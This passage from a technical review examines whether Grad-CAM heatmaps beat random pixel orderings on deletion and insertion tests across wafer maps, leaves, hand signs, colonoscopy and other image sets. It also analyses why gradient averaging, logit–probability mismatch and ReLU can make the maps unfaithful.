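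A random ordering is also an easy baseline to beat on wafer maps. The wafer is round and the frame is square, so about 21% of the pixels are background, and deleting them changes nothing because they are already zero. A ranking that puts the wafer's pixels first, in random order, and the background last would finish deleting the wafer after 79% of the steps. Its expected Deletion AUC is therefore 0.79 times the random score plus 0.21 times the probability that remains for an empty image. If the networks label an empty image "None", that probability averages about one ninth, and the ranking scores roughly 0.4. By this estimate, the ranking would beat Grad-CAM on all three networks, even though it contains no information about the network or the defect.

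### The first pixels to go

A heatmap can rank its top pixels well and still score poorly on the area under the whole curve, and someone looking at a heatmap mostly notices the hottest region. Jia and colleagues therefore also measured how far the probability fell when they deleted only the highest-ranked pixels.

| Network and heatmap | Top 5% deleted | Top 10% deleted | Top 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
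| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.136 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.106 | 0.142 | 0.238 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.362 | 0.492 | 0.589 |

Deleting the 410 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered ResNet18+CBAM's probability by less than five percentage points. Deleting the same number lowered ViT-Tiny's by almost half. These figures have no random control either. As a very rough yardstick, a network whose probability fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as pixels were deleted at random would lose 10 percentage points after a tenth of them were gone. ResNet18+CBAM lost less than that. One possible reason is that its heatmaps tended to be hottest in the same corner of every image, where many pixels are background.

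DenseNet121 lost more probability at the start than ResNet18+CBAM, but had a worse Deletion AUC. Its deletion curve must therefore have started higher or fallen more slowly later. Its heatmaps may rank a few useful pixels near the top but order the rest poorly.

### Differences between the classes

The average over nine classes combines very different scores. The table gives the Deletion AUC for each class, averaged over the three training runs.

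| Class | ResNet18+CBAM | DenseNet121 | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.873 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.644 | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.157 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.762 | 0.641 | 0.553 | 0.094 |
| Loc | 0.548 | 0.745 | 0.619 | 0.246 |
| Center | 0.367 | 0.476 | 0.411 | 0.073 |
| Scratch | 0.596 | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.348 |
| Random | 0.309 | 0.318 | 0.282 | 0.105 |
| Donut | 0.312 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.091 |
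| Near-full | 0.195 | 0.151 | 0.190 | 0.189 |

Jia and colleagues don't report scores for random orderings by class, so we can't conclude that Grad-CAM works well for Near-full wafers and badly for None. The random scores probably vary a great deal between classes too. A None wafer has no defect pattern, and neither does an empty image, so the network may stay confident whatever the order of deletion. On a Near-full wafer, almost every chip has failed. Deleting any large part of it removes what defines the class, so every ordering may score well.

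Tolani's experiment supports this reading of Near-full. It trained networks on altered copies of the maps and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's maps that a network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. When every failed chip was changed to a working one, Near-full scored 0.051. When the failed chips were scattered at random over the wafer, it scored 0.948, higher than the 0.889 for the original maps. The number of failures alone was enough to identify the class. When the evidence is spread this evenly, few pixels matter more than others, so a heatmap can't rank them usefully, and all four scored between 0.151 and 0.195.

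Tolani found that a network given only the layout of the chips, without any failures, still reached an F1 score of 0.900 on Edge-Ring, perhaps because factories that make wafers with certain layouts are prone to certain defects. Jia and colleagues trained different networks, and their networks may not have used the layout. If they did, a heatmap that highlighted only the failed ring would miss the part of their evidence that lay in the wafer's outline and working chips.

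The missing controls could change the interpretation of DenseNet121's result. The None class makes up a ninth of the sample, and DenseNet121 scored 0.873 on it. If a random ordering scored 0.55 on None, that class alone would account for Grad-CAM's entire 0.036 shortfall against random. Dropping None lowers DenseNet121's average to 0.482 and ResNet18+CBAM's to 0.466, but the random average would probably fall too.

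Grad-CAM's blank maps, most of them from the None class, also create ties between pixels. *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for colonoscopy images, publishes its tie-breaking rule and counts the maps affected. Only one of its 6,000 maps was constant, but in 1,233 the cut-off for the hottest area fell among tied pixels. A similar count for the wafer maps would show how much of the None score comes from the sorting routine.

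Rare classes also add some uncertainty. Tolani found only 149 Near-full wafers in the whole collection. A test set with 15% of them has about 22, the number each run needed. If the three runs shared a test set, their 66 Near-full measurements came from roughly the same 22 wafers.

### RISE on the same networks

ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier of the four. A weak classifier might rely on a few obvious pixels, which would make its heatmaps easier to get right. To test this, Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 140 images that all four networks had classified correctly. The Deletion AUC hardly changed, at 0.499 for ResNet18+CBAM, 0.554 for DenseNet121, 0.452 for Swin-Tiny and 0.216 for ViT-Tiny. This rules out misclassified images as the cause of the gap, but ViT-Tiny may still rely on fewer pixels even when it is right.

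RISE is a better test because it works the same way on all four networks. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks on a grid of 8 × 8 cells and scored the resulting maps on one trained network of each type.

| Network | RISE Deletion AUC | RISE Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.091 | 0.858 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.823 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.823 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.818 |

RISE beat chance by a wide margin on every network, so orderings much better than Grad-CAM's existed. On ResNet18+CBAM, RISE's ordering had a Deletion AUC of 0.091, compared with 0.486 for Grad-CAM's. If the probability had dropped suddenly from 1 to 0, the drop would have come after deleting 9% of the image in RISE's order and 49% in Grad-CAM's.

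A coarse grid was again enough for a good ranking, even with 8 × 8-pixel cells, which are larger than ViT-Tiny's patches. With RISE, the convolutional networks scored about as well as ViT-Tiny, so their poor results with Grad-CAM came from the heatmap method, not from resistance to the deletion test. RISE also beat Attention Rollout, although it uses none of the network's internals. This counts against Jia and colleagues' argument that a heatmap is more faithful the more directly it uses the network's decision mechanism.

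RISE's masks and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, so RISE could in principle find places where a hole in the wafer confuses the network, whether or not they contain evidence for the class. The insertion scores make it unlikely that RISE found only places where holes cause confusion, because restoring pixels to an empty image in RISE's order soon brought back the predicted class.

A DenseNet121 example shows the same contrast on a single wafer with a cluster of failures in the middle. Grad-CAM was hottest in the lower left corner, while a map made by covering one part of the wafer at a time highlighted the centre.

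Other gradient-based methods can do well on wafer maps. *ABIGX* (2023) trained a convolutional network on four of the WM-811K defect classes and compared several ways of scoring pixels. Plain pixel gradients had a deletion score of 0.236, where lower is again better. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, scored 0.052. The network and classes differ from those of Jia and colleagues, so these scores are not comparable with Grad-CAM's 0.486. However, the gap between the two methods on the same network suggests that a poor score is not necessarily caused by the use of gradients itself.

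### Implementation checks and limits

A programming error could also produce a pixel ranking no better than chance, so Jia and colleagues checked for several. They confirmed that the gradients at the chosen layers of the two convolutional networks were not zero, that the gradients were taken from the logit rather than the softmax probability, and that each heatmap was computed for the class the network had predicted. In pilot runs, removing Grad-CAM's final ReLU did not materially change the order of the networks by Deletion AUC, so the ReLU is unlikely to have caused the gap between them. This is weaker evidence about the comparison with chance, because removing the ReLU could improve every score without changing the order.

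They tried only one main heatmap method per network, so the experiment does not show whether variants such as Grad-CAM++ would have done better on the convolutional networks. The small images also limit how much fine detail in a heatmap can improve its score. Their bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the measurements, capture variation from the choice of images much better than variation between training runs. They are more confident in their conclusions for the defect classes than for the None class.

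The fill is a more serious limitation. Setting chips inside the wafer to zero can create patterns that the networks never saw in training, so Jia and colleagues advise reading the scores as comparisons under one fill. When they repeated the deletion test with a blurred fill, ResNet18+CBAM with Grad-CAM replaced ViT-Tiny as the best scorer of the four. They published scores for random orderings only with the zero fill, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM beat chance with the blurred one.

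## Other image sets: where Grad-CAM loses to, matches or beats random

Results vary much more on photographs than on wafer maps, which are small, coded images. Grad-CAM does worse than random deletion on plant leaves and colonoscopy images but better on hand signs. A close variant beats random deletion on most of six standard image collections.

### Plant leaves and hand signs

Two of the clearest results conflict, although they come from nearly the same network design. The network in *AgroVisNet* sorts photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants into 12 healthy and diseased classes. The one in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* recognises 38 hand signs. The papers share two authors, and the networks use the same types of building blocks. Each network has just under 300,000 parameters and performs about 133 million multiplications per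 image. The researchers trained both from scratch on 224 × 224-pixel images and scored the heatmaps on 200 test images.

| Images | Ordering | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Leaves | Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Leaves | Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

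The two random deletion scores are almost the same, so both networks lose confidence about equally fast when pixels are deleted at random. The difference is in Grad-CAM's scores, which beat random by 0.130 on hand signs and lose to it by 0.131 on leaves. Grad-CAM++ weights the channels differently, but it also beats random on hand signs and loses to it on leaves.

The random control for leaves used only 50 images, so its score is less certain than the others. Scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much they can vary between images. Even with the largest possible spread, the leaf gap on deletion would be nearly two standard errors, and the hand-sign gap would be more than three. With a more typical spread, the leaf gap would be clearer.

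*AgroVisNet* attributes the poor deletion score to the leaves filling the frame. Signs of disease are spread across the leaf, so deleting a compact region can leave most of the useful texture intact. In the hand-sign photographs, the evidence is concentrated in a small area, and the rest is clothing, furniture or classroom walls. If the heatmap covers the hand, deleting pixels in its order can remove most of the evidence early, whereas many of the pixels deleted in a random order are background.

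This explanation accounts for a tie on leaves better than for a loss. If the evidence were spread evenly and each pixel contributed independently, every ordering would remove it at the same rate and Grad-CAM would score the same as random. To score worse, Grad-CAM must either rank less important pixels first or delete pixels in a pattern that does less damage. The second is plausible because random deletion leaves small holes all over the leaf, whereas deleting in Grad-CAM's order removes one region and leaves the rest intact.

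*AgroVisNet* considers insertion more informative than deletion for these images, and Grad-CAM did beat random on insertion. But the lead was only 0.030, which could be due to chance with 50 control images. The random ordering also left little room for improvement, as it already scored 0.902. The leaf network was more than 90% accurate at four of the five blur strengths tested, so it may already recognise much of the blurred starting image. In that case, restoring the right pixels first cannot help much.

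A third measure, the average confidence drop, is how far the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the heatmap. It was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. *AgroVisNet* concludes that this measure also favours the heatmaps over the control, but it reports no confidence drop for a random map, so the figures can rank the two methods without showing whether either beats chance.

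### Signs of two different fills

Both papers describe the deletion and insertion tests as removing or restoring pixels against a blurred baseline. If both tests had filled the missing pixels from that blurred image, a random ordering should have scored about the same on each. But random orderings scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion for leaves, and 0.211 and 0.605 for hand signs. These gaps of 0.677 and 0.394 are far too large to be sampling error.

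The two tests must therefore have differed in some way that the papers do not describe. Most likely, deletion used a harsher fill, such as black or the mean colour, while insertion started from the blurred image, much as in Petsiuk and colleagues' original protocol. Another possibility is that the software computed the two curves differently.

The comparisons within each test can still be fair if the heatmap and the random ordering used the same fill. On hand signs, Grad-CAM beat the random ordering on both tests, so its advantage does not depend on which fill the researchers used for deletion. The leaf result is harder to interpret because Grad-CAM's loss on deletion and small lead on insertion might reflect the change of fill rather than a difference between removing evidence and restoring it. Running both tests with each fill would show which explanation is right.

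### Colonoscopy images

*endoExplain* found a similar loss on colonoscopy images, using a simpler test. The researchers replaced the 20% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest, all at once, with the mean colour of ImageNet and measured how far the logit for "polyp" fell. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random pixels, 20 times per image.

The classifier was EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with inputs of 256 × 256 pixels. The test covered 1,000 images of polyps and five heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM. XGrad-CAM uses the activations to compute the channel weights. HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell without averaging the gradients first. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the feature maps, regardless of the class.

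| What determined the deleted pixels | Logit drop, 172 high-score images | Logit drop, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |

The high-score group contains the images that the network gave a polyp score of at least 0.90, after a correction for over- or underconfidence. On these images, random deletion lowered the logit more than twice as much as Grad-CAM did, and the 95% intervals do not overlap (1.697 to 2.111 for random deletion, 0.579 to 1.020 for Grad-CAM). HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM came much closer to random deletion, and their intervals overlap with its interval.

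Across all 1,000 test images, deleting the region that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for a polyp raised the polyp logit on average. This result needs more caution because the network often did not recognise these polyps. Of the 721 polyp images used for training, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and stained with dye, and only 19 showed ordinary polyps like those in the test. Only 239 of the 1,000 images had a polyp score of at least 0.80. For many of the others, the heatmap was probably explaining a class that the network did not predict.

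The high-score group largely avoids this problem, and Grad-CAM still lost to random there. The small size of the polyps does not seem to have helped Grad-CAM either. On average, 15.4% of a random heatmap's intensity fell inside the polyp's outline, and because random intensity is spread evenly, the average polyp must cover about 15% of the frame. The network may also have used other parts of the image, particularly since it had learned mainly from dyed tissue.

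This test measures one point on the deletion curve, so its results cannot be converted into a Deletion AUC. Grad-CAM might do relatively better after 5% or 50% of the pixels are removed. *endoExplain* also warns that filling pixels with a mean colour can create unnatural boundaries. It suggests following up with insertion tests and two newer removal tests, ROAD (2022) and ROAR (2019). ROAR retrains the network on the altered images, which takes much more computation.

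### Heatmaps for PCA and SVM layers

The largest comparison with a random control, in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025), tested a variant of Grad-CAM. Omae and Takahashi kept the ImageNet-pretrained convolutional layers of a VGG-16 fixed and trained new fully connected layers for each of six image collections. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress the output of one of these new layers into three numbers. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, made the final decision from those numbers.

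Their heatmaps follow Grad-CAM's steps but replace the gradient of the logit with the gradient of the SVM's score or of one of the PCA numbers. For inputs of 200 × 200 pixels, the map has only 6 × 6 cells. They did not run the deletion or insertion test on ordinary Grad-CAM.

They scored the heatmap and a random ordering for every test image, then compared the paired scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences are consistently in one direction. They corrected the results for the number of tests. The table gives the median scores for the linear SVM, one of the two types they used.

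| Image collection | Test images | Heatmap deletion | Random deletion | Heatmap insertion | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.416 | 0.532 | 0.676 | 0.496 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.668 | 0.546 |
| Blood-MNIST (blood cells) | 3,421 | 0.450 | 0.504 | 0.635 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10,000 | 0.427 | 0.458 | 0.529 | 0.451 |
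| Chest X-rays | 1,288 | 0.714 | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.834 |
| Dogs and cats | 4,652 | 0.470 | 0.622 | 0.821 | 0.588 |

Omae and Takahashi tested 20 combinations across both types of SVM and the PCA heatmaps. The heatmap beat random significantly in all 20 on insertion and in 17 on deletion. The three exceptions were all PCA heatmaps, one on CIFAR-10 and two on chest X-rays. Omae and Takahashi left out four other PCA heatmaps that were almost blank, which makes the total look slightly better. The 12 SVM heatmaps, which are closest to ordinary Grad-CAM because they explain a class decision, beat random significantly on both tests in every collection.

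Some of these wins are small. On clothing and CIFAR-10, the linear SVM's heatmap beat random deletion by about 0.03. Swin-Tiny's gap on wafer maps was similar, at 0.035, and was statistically borderline with 198 images. With thousands of images and a paired test, the same gap can be statistically clear. Whether a heatmap is reported as better than random can therefore depend partly on the size of the study. The gaps for dogs and cats (0.152) and chest X-rays (0.178) are much larger.

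The random scores also suggest that both tests used the same fill, because the median deletion and insertion scores differ by at most 0.058 in all 20 combinations. Deletion is slightly higher in 19 of them. A scoring rule that counts only the starting point of each step would produce this pattern, because deletion starts from the intact image and insertion from the empty one.

### Industrial defects and ImageNet photographs

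Jia and colleagues repeated part of their wafer experiment on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. They combined its 15 categories into a single task of telling good items from defective ones. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and took 256 × 256 pixel inputs. They trained each network once and scored the heatmaps on 200 defective items.

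For these images, they reported a comparison with RISE but no random ordering. Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion on all three networks with spatial feature maps, the reverse of the wafer results. Because both tests used a zero fill, Insertion AUC minus Deletion AUC averages zero for a random ordering, so this difference can replace the missing control.

| Network | Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Difference |
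|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | +0.433 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | +0.019 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | +0.400 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | +0.218 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | +0.273 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | −0.001 |

By this measure, Grad-CAM clearly beat chance on all three networks. The smallest difference, 0.273, is more than five standard errors from zero even if the scores varied as much as possible between images. On the wafer maps, the differences for the same three types of network were between −0.014 and +0.048.

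RISE did no better than chance on ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, so outscoring it on those models is weak evidence for Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues tried finer masks, which did not consistently help, but they did not vary the number of masks or the fill. Attention Rollout also lost most of its advantage, with its difference on ViT-Tiny falling from 0.482 on wafer maps to 0.085 here.

The best available evidence for ordinary photographs is also indirect. Englebert and colleagues found differences of 0.40 and 0.35 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, close to those on MVTec AD. Grad-CAM thus appears to do much better than chance on the kind of images for which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it.

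### Patterns across the image sets

The table lists these results alongside those for the wafer maps. "Indirect" means that the comparison with chance uses the difference between insertion and deletion.

| Images | Main subject | Network training | Input width (pixels) | Grad-CAM against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps | Varies from a small cluster to the whole wafer | From scratch | 64 | About equal |
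| Plant leaves | Leaf filling most of the frame | From scratch | 224 | Worse on deletion |
| Colonoscopy | Polyp covering about 15% of the frame | Pretrained | 256 | Worse on deletion |
| Hand signs | Hand in a small part of the frame | From scratch | 224 | Better |
| Six collections (PCA and SVM variants) | Varies | Pretrained | 200 | Better in 17 of 20 deletion tests |
| MVTec AD | Defect on a product or material | Pretrained | 256 | Better (indirect) |
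| ImageNet | Usually one main object | Trained on ImageNet | 224 | Better (indirect) |

Grad-CAM seems to do best when the evidence is concentrated in one part of the image, the network has learned from ImageNet, and the input is reasonably large. This pattern comes from only a few studies, which also differ in their fills, numbers of classes and heatmap layers. Each of the three conditions has exceptions.

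The best evidence that Grad-CAM does better on smaller subjects is the contrast between leaves and hand signs, because the two networks are so similar. But Grad-CAM lost to random on polyps, which are fairly small, and its SVM variant easily beat random on dogs and cats, which often fill much of the picture. Pretraining could explain most of the results, but Grad-CAM did badly on the pretrained colonoscopy network and well on the hand-sign network, which was not pretrained.

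Input size could partly explain the wafer results, since a larger input gives the last layer more cells. Swin-Tiny's final grid has 2 × 2 cells for a wafer map and 8 × 8 for an MVTec photograph. But the leaf results show that a large input is not enough to beat random. The grid doesn't need to be very fine either, because the PCA and SVM heatmaps usually beat random with 6 × 6 cells.

The results on MVTec AD and wafer maps cannot separate these causes, because image size, pretraining, image type and task all differ between the two. Training the same networks on wafer maps enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, with and without ImageNet weights, would show how much of the difference comes from input size and pretraining.

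## Turning gradients into channel weights

Grad-CAM first averages the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per channel. Two published explanations attribute unfaithful heatmaps to this step. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that the averaging discards information about location. Jia and colleagues argue that gradients are too indirect, and that a heatmap is more faithful if it is derived from the network's own decision mechanism. Grad-CAM's results also vary widely between image sets, and neither explanation accounts for the poor scores of ResNet18+CBAM on wafer maps.

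### What averaging discards

Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 in each of two cells, with a gradient of 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The channel raises the class score in the first cell and lowers it in the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a channel weight of 0, so the channel contributes nothing to the heatmap. HiResCAM, proposed by Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives [4, −4]. The ReLU changes this to [4, 0], which marks the cell that supports the class.

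Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's value for a cell is

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

To build the heatmap, Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by a single number, the channel's average gradient, instead of multiplying each cell by its own gradient. That number can flip the sign of the whole map, but it can't make one cell count for the class and another against it.

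The averaging can also change the total. For one channel with gradients $g$ and activations $A$ over $Z$ cells,

$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}A_{ij} = Z\,\bar g\,\bar A + Z\,\mathrm{cov}(g,A)$$

HiResCAM's cells add up to the whole right-hand side, but Grad-CAM's add up to only the first term, which omits the covariance. The covariance is large when activations and gradients are high in the same cells. For example, with activations [4, 0] and gradients [1, −1], HiResCAM gives [4, 0], while Grad-CAM gives a blank map because the gradients average to zero.

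Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single linear layer takes all the cells of the last feature maps as input. The gradient at each cell is then the layer's learned weight for that cell, so the cells of the HiResCAM heatmap add up to the logit minus the bias. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or when applied to earlier layers.

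The HiResCAM paper measured how far each map was from the exact contributions, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one linear layer without pooling. The models were trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, while Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The two maps therefore differ, but these distances don't measure how much the difference would matter in a deletion test. On chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for an abnormality in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

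*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much the averaging discards. It arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every value in a column with the column's average, so all channels share one uniform spatial pattern. On real images, even the best-fitting shared pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients, so Grad-CAM's uniform pattern kept at most that much.

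Keeping more of the gradient does not guarantee a better heatmap. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scored each heatmap by dividing the share of its intensity inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image. Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02, but a map that kept only the few strongest patterns in the gradient scored 2.19.

Deletion results also conflict. HiResCAM beat Grad-CAM in *endoExplain*'s test on colonoscopy images, but Poolpol and colleagues found the reverse with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The transformer's Deletion AUC was 0.336 with Grad-CAM, 0.417 with HiResCAM and 0.512 with a random ordering. Grad-CAM's averaging may sometimes help by smoothing out noisy gradients.

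### Networks that end in pooling

Many networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Averaging the gradients loses nothing in these networks because, as shown in the comparison with CAM, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map matches CAM's, and its values add up to the logit minus the bias. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the same map in this case. These results hold only for the layer that feeds directly into the pooling.

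Without the ReLU, such a map could never score worse than chance in a test that deletes cells and records the logit. Setting all the activations in one cell to zero lowers the logit by exactly that cell's value, so deleting cells from the highest value to the lowest makes the logit as low as possible at every step.

The real test deletes pixels and records a probability. So when Grad-CAM scores poorly on a network of this kind, the cause must be the step from cells to pixels, the one from logits to probabilities, or the ReLU.

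### From logits to probabilities

A ranking of cells that is perfect for a class's logit can be wrong for its probability. Suppose a network has two classes, Center and Loc, and a feature map with two cells. The first cell adds 5 to both logits, and the second adds 3 to Center alone.

| | Center logit | Loc logit | Probability of Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| First cell deleted | 3 | 0 | 95% |
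| Second cell deleted | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Grad-CAM's map for Center is [5, 3], so the test deletes the first cell first. The Center logit falls by 5, but the probability does not change because the Loc logit falls by the same amount. Only the second cell separates the two classes. Subtracting the Loc map from the Center map gives [0, 3], which ranks the cells by their effect on the probability.

More generally, two networks can give identical probabilities for every image but have different Grad-CAM maps. Adding the same number $v_k$ to every class's weight for channel $k$ shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but it adds the term $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k v_k A^k$ to each Grad-CAM map. RISE avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities.

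Jia and colleagues took their gradients from the logit but scored the heatmaps on the probability. Several wafer classes involve similar clusters of failed chips, so their logits may share much of the same evidence. Mapping the difference between the top two classes' logits would be an easy way to test whether this matters. The mismatch can't be a problem everywhere, since Grad-CAM appears to do much better than chance on ImageNet photographs despite it.

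### The layers in the wafer experiment

Whether averaging loses information depends on what lies between the layer that Grad-CAM uses and the final linear layer. Jia and colleagues' parameter counts help to establish this for the two convolutional networks. They report 11,219,793 parameters for ResNet18+CBAM and 6,956,809 for DenseNet121. These counts match the standard designs exactly if a single linear layer connects the pooled features, 512 in ResNet18+CBAM and 1,024 in DenseNet121, to the nine classes. A layer that took each cell as a separate input would need several times as many weights.

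| Network | Layer used for Grad-CAM | Steps before the linear layer | Does averaging lose information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | Output of the last attention module | Pooling | No |
| DenseNet121 | Last dense block | Normalisation, ReLU, pooling | Yes |
| Swin-Tiny | Final stage | Normalisation, pooling | Yes |

For ResNet18+CBAM, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is an exact breakdown of the logit, and HiResCAM would produce the same map. Yet the heatmap's Deletion AUC was about the same as that of a random ordering, so averaging the gradients can't be the reason for the poor score. On MVTec AD, the same type of network and heatmap method did much better than chance, which also suggests that averaging isn't the cause.

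DenseNet121 is different. In the standard implementation, the output of the last dense block goes through a normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel, and then a ReLU. Where the ReLU outputs zero, a small change in the activation has no effect on the logit, so the gradient is zero. In the other cells of the channel, the gradient has a constant value $s_k$. If a fraction $f_k$ of the cells are active, the average is

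$$\alpha^c_k=s_k f_k$$

Grad-CAM thus gives too little weight to channels that respond in only a few cells. For example, two channels on a 2 × 2 grid might have the values [4, −1; −1, −1] and [1, 1; 1, 3], with equal class weights and a normalisation that changes nothing. The ReLU turns the first channel into [4, 0; 0, 0], so the cells contribute to the logit in the proportions [5, 1; 1, 3], with the top left contributing most. But Grad-CAM gives the first channel a quarter of the second channel's weight because only one of its four cells is active. The resulting map is [2, 0.75; 0.75, 2.75], which peaks in the bottom right.

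HiResCAM gets this example right, though at the dense block it would still miss any shift that the normalisation adds. The *Introduction* in the documentation for pytorch-grad-cam, a popular library, recommends a slightly later layer for DenseNet161, a larger network of the same family. In the usual implementation, that layer is the normalisation itself, which still comes before the ReLU, so HiResCAM would be exact there but Grad-CAM would not.

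Averaging may therefore have contributed to DenseNet121's score, which was slightly worse than random. Running HiResCAM on the normalisation layer would show how much it contributed. Swin-Tiny's standard design normalises each cell separately before pooling, so its gradients also differ between cells.

The same detail matters when comparing published results for the two methods. Both *endoExplain* and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which normally end in pooling and one linear layer. With that ending, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the layer that feeds the pooling. The two methods gave different results in these studies, so the chosen layers probably came before the final normalisation and activation function.

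### Blank maps

A network can give a class a high probability even when Grad-CAM's map for that class is blank. Suppose a wafer network with zero biases gives None a logit of −0.5 and each of the other eight classes −6. The softmax then gives None a probability of 97%. If the network ends in pooling, the cells of the None map add up to −0.5 before the ReLU. If all the cells are negative, the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. None has the highest probability because the other classes' logits are even lower, but Grad-CAM doesn't use those logits in its map for None.

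A large bias can have a similar effect. Most of the wafer maps belong to the None class, so training may have raised that class's bias. The network could then predict None without positive evidence from any cell.

A map of the difference between the top two classes' scores avoids this. If the biases are zero, the map's cells add up to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. That lead is positive, so at least one cell must be positive.

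Jia and colleagues noticed the blank maps when they measured how much each heatmap changed after small rotations, shifts or noise were applied to the image. For DenseNet121, the median similarity between the original and new heatmaps was about 0.99, but a group of images, mostly None wafers with blank maps, had similarities near zero. Blank or nearly blank maps also occurred in other classes. For one Center wafer, ResNet18+CBAM's heatmap was almost uniformly dark, despite an obvious cluster of failed chips in the middle.

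A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*, which is about all-zero maps, recommends inspecting the activations and gradients separately, because mostly negative gradients could be the cause. This check also shows whether the gradients are exactly zero. If they are, every channel weight is zero too, and removing the ReLU would not help.

### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues propose a broader explanation, which they call the native-readout hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the further a method is from the mechanism the network uses to decide, the less faithful its heatmap can be in a given deletion test. They judge this distance by how directly the method reads the network's internal operations and how fine its grid is. They classify Attention Rollout as a native readout because it uses the attention matrices that move information around a transformer, and Grad-CAM as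 a proxy because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

Rollout works as follows. Let $B^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over its attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so Rollout mixes the matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

$$R^{(\ell)}=\left(\tfrac12 B^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I\right)R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

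The heatmap is the final matrix's row for the class token, the summary vector the network uses to predict the class.

The hypothesis led to five predictions:

1. Native readouts should score better than gradient-based heatmaps.
2. The ranking should not follow classification accuracy.
3. It should stay the same across training runs.
4. RISE, which ignores the network's internals, should shrink the differences between networks.
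5. A transformer with spatial feature maps, such as Swin-Tiny, should suit Grad-CAM much as a convolutional network does.

Jia and colleagues found support for all five predictions on wafer maps. But the first four would also hold if Grad-CAM consistently failed on these networks for another reason, such as a coarse grid, so they don't show that indirectness is the cause.

### The ablations on ViT-Tiny

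To separate the possible causes, Jia and colleagues applied three heatmap methods to ViT-Tiny: Rollout, Grad-CAM, and the attention from the class token to the patches in the final layer alone.

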